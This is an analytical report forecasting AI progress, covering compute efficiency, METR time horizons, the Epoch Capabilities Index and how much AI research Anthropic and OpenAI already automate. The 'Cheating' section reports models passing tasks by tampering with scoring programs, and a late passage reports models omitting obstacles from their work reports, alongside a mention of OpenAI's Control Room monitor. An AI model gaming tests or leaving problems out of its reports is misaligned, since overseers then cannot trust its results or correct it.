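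Small models have little capacity to spare for junk data, so clean data probably helps them more than it helps large ones. Patel and Han also think many new model designs were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs stable, which a small experiment can't measure. Neither study rules out rapid progress in methods, but both make it risky to assume that efficiency will keep multiplying if compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, a sudden leap in algorithms wouldn't improve capability until more chips were available.

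### The curve that Anthropic showed investors

In November 2026 a slide from Anthropic's presentation to investors seemed to show efficiency improving faster and faster. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) translates the slide's title as "Pretraining compute multiplier over time (code)". The slide plots a line from July 2024 to October 2026 on a logarithmic axis, where a constant yearly rate of improvement would appear as a straight line. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) describes the line as bending upward.

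The vertical axis has no numbers, so the curve could represent a rise from 2x a year to 3x, or from 10x to 30x. According to a footnote, the points come from internal approximations and are only illustrative. Omar Khattab, a researcher at MIT, said the footnote left the chart without content. A former Anthropic employee replied that such wording is routine legal caution and that people should take the chart seriously.

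Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after about four months, drew attention to the slide and called the progress "superexponential". He said his confidentiality agreement prevented him from disclosing the absolute figures, and he conceded that the chart does not strictly imply a software intelligence explosion. Anthropic did not comment, and one website said it could not independently confirm the slide's origin.

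As Anthropic prepared to sell shares, its case to investors depended on efficiency. In the presentation video, co-founder Tom Brown explained that a multiplier of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute, and that multipliers accumulate. He said Claude could eventually find multipliers itself. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from the company's prospectus that "closing the loop" by having Claude do this is the core of its business plan. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that the company also stressed the fall in its compute spending, from 251% of sales in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026.

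The offering document reports a gain of more than 4x in "compute efficiency" between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, but this measures revenue per unit of compute, so higher prices or busier chips would raise it even if training had not improved. The slide covers only code, and if its baseline is a fixed method from 2024, larger runs could account for part of the rise. The slide is a reason to ask Anthropic for the figures, but forecasters can't put it into a model.

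### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Since 2024, developers have made much of their progress by using reinforcement learning and letting models work longer on each question, neither of which the scaling law covers. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Every model that set a new top score on the Rosetta Stone scale between October 2024 and late 2025 was a reasoning model.

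Reinforcement learning still depends on pretraining, because a model has to succeed occasionally before a program can reward its successes. Millidge notes that language models had become good enough to do so by the time reinforcement learning took off. A model as weak as GPT-2 would have produced almost nothing to reward.

A developer pays for training once and spreads the expense over all its users, but pays for longer thinking every time someone asks a question. Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning mostly helps by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, so its benefits add to the cost of every use.

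He also thinks reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for US school students. With 100 times as much thinking, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose roughly half as much, from about 33% to 66%. A 60-point gain from reinforcement learning would therefore take two successive 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times as much compute.

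Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that although a new capability is often expensive at first, it does not stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. After allowing for its higher price per token, the cost had fallen about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs across tasks fall 5x to 10x a year. At the faster rate, a job that cost $50,000 when AI could first do it would cost $500 two years later.

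Ord estimated the 10,000x from charts whose horizontal axes OpenAI had stripped of numbers, and he had few points to estimate the slope from. Epoch AI adds that the slope isn't fixed. In one later study, performance rose more than twice as steeply with an improved reinforcement learning method as with a standard one, though the study used much less compute than o1 did.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the cost of useful work may be falling more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score, because small distilled models do especially well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found rapidly falling prices for a fixed score but noted that many new records had required more expensive models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a chip shortage will raise the price of the best models while ordinary users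 move to cheaper ones that catch up quickly.

Newer models can cost more to run without being worse value, because they also take on larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* concludes that most recent progress probably didn't come from unsustainable spending on model reasoning. A separate Redwood Research analysis found that leading models cost about 3% as much as a person on the longest tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, and that this share has not risen as the tasks got longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows up to five times the cost of human labour, so the cost of these tasks could rise more than 160-fold (5 ÷ 0.03) and still meet that part of the definition.

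Ord's point about launch prices therefore matters most for frontier capabilities, and much less for work that AI could already do a year ago. His estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning is harder for outsiders to judge, because companies don't publish the curves needed to settle it.

### Which tasks become possible

Forecasters can't tell from any of these quantities what a model will be able to do. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a drop from 1.814 to 1.778 could come from better legal reasoning or from better guesses at football scores. Researchers also can't compare losses across models trained on different data, so Patel and Han used a set of mostly multiple-choice tests instead.

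Ho and colleagues connect general capability to particular tests with an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Suppose a test has a slope of 4 (an invented value) and the leading models start one unit below its difficulty. Leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so yearly scores would be about 2%, 14%, 60% and 93%. Capability rises by the same amount each year, but the test looks almost impossible for the first two years.

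To predict the jump, a forecaster needs to know the test's difficulty in advance, and Ho and colleagues say their method probably overestimates the difficulty of tests that nearly every model fails. The problem is worse for real work, because nobody has placed a task like "run a research project for six months" on the difficulty scale. A forecaster could correctly project 20,000x more effective compute and still not know whether the resulting model could run such a project. To predict which tasks a model will be able to do, forecasters need other evidence as well, such as trends in measured performance.

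### If the text runs out

The scaling law also shows why data matters so much. If Chinchilla had been 1,000 times larger but trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, its predicted loss would have been 1.861. Increasing compute only tenfold, with more data as well as a larger model, gives almost the same loss, 1.865, so nearly all of the additional compute in the first case would be wasted.

Chinchilla's balance of data and model size implies that a run of 5e29 FLOP in 2030 would need about 1.3 quadrillion tokens. That is about three times the low end of the supply Epoch AI projected in 2024, but well below the high end. Developers can repeat text, but Patel and Han note that training for dozens of passes on a small, clean collection works less well than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. Most of the improvements they measured came from filtering the same stock of web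 pages, and there is a limit to how much filtering can help.

Synthetic data is the main reply. A model can attempt thousands of mathematics problems, a program can check the answers, and the developer can train the next model on the correct solutions. The checking adds information that the first model didn't have. Reinforcement learning goes further, because the model learns from its own attempts and the developer supplies only tasks and a way to score them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions of dollars on data, including such tasks.

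These methods work best where results are easy to check, as they are for code but not for business strategy. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested that automated researchers could speed up the search for better data, since much of that work is trying a mixture of data and seeing how a model trained on it performs.

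Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and they say they have no particular reason to think it will fail. Their results make it more urgent to find out whether synthetic data can replace new text. If it can't, the largest source of efficiency they measured will run out when the largest training runs need it most.

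## Extrapolating measured capability

Many forecasters predict which tasks future models will manage by extending the trend in what models have already done. They mostly use two measures. METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) expresses it as a score on a scale built from many benchmarks.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

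METR introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The method uses a collection of tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds and the hardest about 30 hours. Each task has full instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that about four people usually attempt each task. METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate of the time.

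The model then attempts each task about six times, with software tools but no human help. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. A higher α means a more able model, and a higher β means that success falls off more sharply as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the value at which p is 0.8 on the same curve.

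Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is an example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. With t in minutes, those two points imply that β is about 0.41 and α about 3.3, so the odds of success fall by a third each time the task doubles in length. The curve predicts 71% success on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks.

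Finally, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line to the leading models. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

The name "time horizon" misleads people because a two-hour horizon measures how hard the task is, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

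### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
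| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The first five values come from METR (2026), which re-estimated 14 models in January on a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. Opus 4.5 therefore has a slightly longer horizon here than in the worked example. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

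METR's curve fitting had a mistake that made the curves too shallow or too steep to match the results, which inflated recent models' horizons. METR corrected it in March 2026, lowering some of those horizons by up to 20%. Benjamin Todd's essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts Opus 4.6 at 14 hours, while Lee's April figure is 12. The five January values in the table are uncorrected, so the later ones among them are slightly too high.

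METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on November 20. The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

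### Why the doubling time ranges from 89 days to seven months

People quote very different doubling times from METR's data, and most of the difference comes from where they start the line.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer rate (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
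| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

Horizons grew slowly until about 2024 and quickly afterwards, so a trend line that begins in 2019 averages two different periods. Forecasters who expect the faster growth to continue will use a doubling time of 89 days, while those who think it was a temporary surge will prefer the long-run average of six and a half to seven months. Four months is a common compromise.

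The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task collection, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower early values and higher later ones make the trend steeper, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023 but none for the 89-day estimate.

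METR's formula assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship instead, and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Leading models crossed this easier range in the period between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, which may explain some of the rapid growth in trend lines that start in 2023 or 2024.

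The trend still appears when ability isn't converted into hours. The statisticians plotted their own estimates of each model's ability this way, and the result was almost identical to METR's chart.

### Extending the line to a month and a year

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings, because log₂(167/16) = 3.4, and going from 16 to 2,000 takes 7.0. Multiplying by the doubling time and counting from March 2026 gives these dates (all arithmetic):

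| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| Four months | April 2027 | July 2028 |
| 207 days (about seven months) | February 2028 | February 2030 |

Even in the slowest row, the length of task that AI can complete reaches one working year by early 2030. The method's first paper, published in 2025, predicted that AI would handle many month-long software tasks within five years if its results carried over to real work. Every row reaches month-long tasks sooner than that.

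The starting point is also uncertain. Sixteen hours is a lower bound for Mythos Preview, at the limit of what the test can measure. Todd estimated a horizon of about 40 hours from the model's score on an internal Anthropic index. Starting from 40 hours would bring every date forward by 1.3 doublings, which is four months in the first row and nine in the last.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents and the software business, projects the same two lengths more carefully. It leaves out models above 16 hours and refits the trend line 10,000 times with different selections of models to get a range of dates for each milestone. The range doesn't include uncertainty about METR's tasks. The paper presents the dates as conditional on the trend continuing, not as a forecast that AI will replace software products.

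Reaching 2,000 hours would also mean less than it seems to. METR's timings come from people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knows the project may be far quicker. The task also has to be one connected piece of work, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

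Epoch AI calculates the ECI without human timings. It uses Ho and colleagues' S-shaped curve to estimate every model's capability and every test's difficulty together, so models don't need to have taken the same tests. If one model shares a test with a second, and the second shares a different test with a third, the first and third can be placed on the same scale.

Todd counts 37 benchmarks in the index, which makes it much broader than METR's collection, but its units have no everyday meaning. The scale is anchored at an arbitrary score of 130 for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. Nobody can say what a model that scores 170 will be able to do, only that it should beat one that scores 160 on most tests.

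Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which matches the middle row of the projection. This match supports the projection less than it seems to, because the rule was derived from models that METR had measured.

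Both measures also favour the same subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools, but that benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

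### Tests that models outgrow

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that people can solve completely, came out in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up used by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, and 99.9% with software that managed its context using methods OpenAI had designed. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared it saturated.

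Scores near 100% are as unhelpful for forecasting as scores near zero. When a model already scores 97.6%, a slightly better model and a much better one would get nearly the same score.

METR designed its measure to get around this by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, but the measure needs tasks that the best models fail. The January collection had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. People had been timed on only five of these, and METR estimated the times for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) reports that even this larger collection was nearly saturated.

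Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the results do little to limit how high the curve can go, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66. David Rein of METR wrote of such results, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be real or a statistical artefact.

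Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing four people on a single 2,000-hour task would take 8,000 hours of skilled work. Nguyen and Fithian doubt that the method can easily go beyond the present 30 hours. They add that the relationship between human time and difficulty might be different for longer tasks, which could make the line steeper or flatter even if the pace of AI progress stayed the same.

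### Cheating

A model can sometimes pass a task without doing it, for example by finding the expected answer or tampering with the scoring program. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious attempts, which several people then review and rescore. In January, it also rewrote or removed some tasks that were too easy to cheat on.

Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of these decisions can change the headline estimate. Suppose a model completes half of the 16-hour tasks without cheating, and counting the runs where it cheated would raise that to 60%. If its success rate falls with task length as slowly as that of Opus 4.5, counting those runs would double its time horizon to 32 hours (our calculation). In June 2026, METR gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead of one because of cheating, and it didn't regard them as robust.

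There is no neutral way to score a task on which the model cheated. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may hide an ability the model would have used if it couldn't cheat.

### Success half the time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for language models, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. An employer couldn't rely on a worker who fails half the time. Marcus points out that Mythos Preview had exceeded the range METR's tasks could measure only at that level, and that there was plenty of room left at 80% or 95%.

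The 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% ones. Todd puts Opus 4.6's at about one hour, and Naam puts Mythos Preview's at four hours. Todd had suggested watching whether Mythos would reach six hours. If the 80% horizon starts at four hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it would reach a working month around the end of 2027 and a working year in March 2029 (our calculation). Both dates are eight months later than for the 50% horizon.

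Requiring higher reliability therefore delays the milestones but doesn't prevent them, as long as the time horizons at different success rates keep growing at similar rates. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates but has not measured a 99% horizon. That would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

A 50% horizon also mostly reflects a mix of tasks a model can and can't do, rather than even odds on each one. On tasks of about one and a half to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of model-task pairs gave the same result on every attempt. Someone who knows which tasks a model can do will find it much more dependable than the average suggests. Marcus's objection has more force for new kinds of work, where nobody yet knows which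 tasks the model can do.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that this makes the results almost worthless as evidence about jobs. The tasks involve no cooperation or competition with others and seldom require using a limited resource sparingly, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. He also thinks that METR timed too few people and that they were too similar to its own staff.

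METR had listed most of the differences itself and had scored its tasks for messiness. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that the longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and that none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. AI did worse on the messier tasks, but it improved at a similar rate on tidy and messy ones. Forecasting depends on whether this pattern holds for work beyond the range METR tested, which the 2025 data can't establish.

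Later evidence shows how large the difference in level can be. METR's *Notes* summarise a study which found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI agents' code changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

Naam makes the most quantitative case against the charts, using data that OpenAI and Google released on how AI performs in their own research. He calculates that their models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

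Some of this gap depends on whose task times are used. Naam says an expert in a task's field may finish it up to ten times faster than the general programmers METR hired. If that applied in full, a gap of three to four times would remain (arithmetic), which is about two doublings, or eight months at the middle rate. A constant gap of that size would barely affect a forecast for 2030. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected between June and October 2026. This comparison covers a short period and a single company, but it would be useful to repeat.

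METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, such as self-driving and computer use, with less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends, though the length of the tasks AI could do differed greatly between areas. The method didn't work for video understanding, where the time a task took people had little to do with whether AI could do it.

### Whether the line will bend

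METR chose an exponential trend, a straight line on a logarithmic chart, because it fitted the data for models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth did. An S-shaped curve is harder to rule out because its early part looks exponential, and tiny changes in the data would put its estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

Many people expect the trend to bend upward. According to Todd, they reason that once AI has learned to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks, the same skills should carry it through several months. A reader replied that human careers don't work like that, since a junior developer who can deliver a feature in a few weeks isn't necessarily ready to direct a project lasting years.

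*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts that time horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the rapid growth since 2024 to developers using much more compute for reinforcement learning, starting from a small base. They can't keep up that rate of increase once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their compute. A reader commented that the 80% time horizons had already returned to their older, slower trend after o3.

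Mythos Preview didn't fit that pattern. Its 80% horizon was four hours, two doublings above that of Opus 4.6, which had come out about two months earlier. But Todd suspects an unusually large increase in training compute, because the model cost about five times as much to use. A company can't repeat such an increase every few months.

METR's public series has no comparable measurement after Mythos, so the ECI is the better guide to progress since then. The best ECI score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which works out to about 16 points a year and is close to the trend since 2024. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, but the ECI shows no clear speed-up or slowdown.

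## Measuring how much AI research AI already does

A benchmark can show that a model can do research tasks, but not how much research it does at the company that built it. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports this progress but acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development. Measuring that speedup requires evidence from inside the companies.

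Developers often report an automation share, the fraction of AI research and development that AI systems do. That share depends heavily on what they count. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, but by the company's broader measure it leads only 26% of the research and development work.

### Who does what in the six phases

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into six phases and more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for faults. The model for this list is a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks, but whose entry for computer scientists is too vague to track automation. The table combines Epoch AI's phases with evidence from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and from a test of research agents by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended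 AI research?*

| Phase | What it covers | What AI does now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Very little high-level planning | Set priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Proposes sensible hypotheses | Choose convincing data and tests, and rethink a design that fails |
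| Build | Code and datasets | Writes most of the code at some companies | Review the code |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving users | Launches experiments, monitors runs and fixes faults | Step in during longer tasks |
| Analyze | Experiments, models and outside work | Reviews literature, runs checks and finds many flaws | Judge which flaws matter and which results to pursue |
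| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions | Drafts papers and reports | Make them readable |

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into these phases. In January 2026, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, and one has stopped because the agents now do so much of the troubleshooting.

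High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output. OpenAI measured output in tokens, which probably understates planning, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. But the company says that people set its research priorities.

AI may be getting better at smaller research decisions. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next step a person chose in a research session with the one a model would have chosen. Opus 4.5 made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing the next step is still much easier than choosing the project or recognising a dead end, and Anthropic regards those last two as human strengths for now.

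Researchers interviewed in 2024 for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* said that forming hypotheses was quick and implementing them was slow, though both were crucial. AI has therefore made the most progress on the part of the job that used to take the most time.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

The 80% figure in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* is Claude's share of merged code, meaning code that Anthropic has accepted into its shared software. That share was in the low single digits before February 2025 and passed 80% in May 2026. This measure leaves out drafts that nobody used, but it counts a line of routine testing code the same as a line that implements a new training method.

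Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, covers more than code. It uses levels of automation, and Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale is a good guide to such levels. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is occasionally convenient. At 2, it speeds up parts of a task that a person drives, and at 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, which Epoch AI labels "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

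Anthropic also uses the word "leads" for its level 4, where Claude does the work under human supervision. By its count, Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. The company used its own models to rate the work. Even if the ratings are accurate, the share of work that reaches level 4 can jump after a modest change, because a task that moves only from 3.9 to 4.1 is then counted in full.

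OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where a workday is eight hours. Before June, total agent running time had been lower than total human working time. The median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which we calculate is about $150,000 over a working year of 250 days. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

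Agents accounted for 76% of the combined hours (3.1 ÷ 4.1), but an hour of running time isn't the same as an hour of a researcher's work. The agents' hours include failed attempts, and several agents may be trying the same thing. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, which might have been a brief correction or a rescue of a failing attempt.

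Based on this evidence, OpenAI declared that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a required success rate or a limit on how much direction humans can give.

Outsiders can't check most of these numbers. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. OpenAI's use of Epoch AI's phases is a step towards figures outsiders could compare, but Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet published the same measure for the same month.

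### A flat line in OpenAI's data

Naam, the critic of benchmark-based time horizons, thinks OpenAI's September data show a flat 80% time horizon on real research tasks in 2026. But OpenAI says that success rates generally rose from January to July on tasks of several lengths.

Both could be right. In a made-up example, if agents' success rate rose from 40% to 60% on four-hour tasks but stayed at 80% on 15-minute tasks, they would have become much more useful, but their 80% horizon would still be 15 minutes.

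Engineers and researchers also delegate larger and more important pieces of work as the systems improve, according to Clark (2026) in *Automating AI Research*. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic and so has a stake in this claim, but the effect is plausible. If researchers give a better agent vaguer instructions and messier problems, its success rate could stay the same even though the agent has improved. OpenAI's estimates of how long a person would take don't fully correct for this, since two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. The flat success rate is therefore better evidence about how reliably agents handle the work they now get than about whether the models have improved, though reliability may matter more to research staff.

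### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI rates its models' ability to contribute to AI research under its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next threshold, Critical, means fully automated AI research. A model meets it either by being a superhuman research-scientist agent or by producing a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

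OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three of the company's July models below High for AI self-improvement. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol below High, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at this level, but an internal model may have reached it earlier. Mowshowitz lists the five tests from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

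| Test | Stage | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Work out from code and logs why an OpenAI experiment failed |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a small program that makes a calculation run faster on an OpenAI chip without changing the output |
| NanoGPT | Secondary | Reduce the time it takes to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve a trained model at one task within a fixed budget of time and compute |
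| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Build a model from competition data and predict examples it hasn't seen |

Mowshowitz calls the NanoGPT result a huge jump. But Astra and Sol scored very close together on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, though they differed substantially on a number of other tests. The High rating may therefore reflect an advantage in particular kinds of research engineering more than a large lead in general ability.

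A model could do well on all five tests without choosing a research question. The tests therefore suit the High threshold, which describes an assistant engineer, but they provide little evidence about Critical, which would require replacing the research staff. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are good enough only when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

There is no public measure of how far AI remains from Critical. According to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026), METR concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol neither enabled fully automated AI research nor reached Critical. Astra is a later and stronger model, but in OpenAI's September account, people set priorities and step into most half-day tasks, which suggests the company is a long way from full automation. The alternative criterion for Critical requires progress five times as fast as in 2024.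 METR's estimate for Anthropic was about twice the historical rate, which would fall well short, though it is for a different company and uses a different baseline.

Supervising the models also takes work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before expanding Astra's internal use, OpenAI built a central system, Control Room, that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. In reports on their work, both new models also omit obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did. A researcher with a dozen agents depends on those reports, so checking them may take up some of the time she saves.

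### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested the part of research that OpenAI's five evaluations leave out. They gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agent couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

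One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when tables of data no longer resemble those a model was built for. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credits for model use, separate credits for chips, and full access to a computer and the web. It could delegate work to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers.

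The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty chip set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The researchers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

They rejected both papers anyway, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the data paper 1. The agents had discarded their best ideas after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The data agent dropped six approaches within fourteen hours, then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

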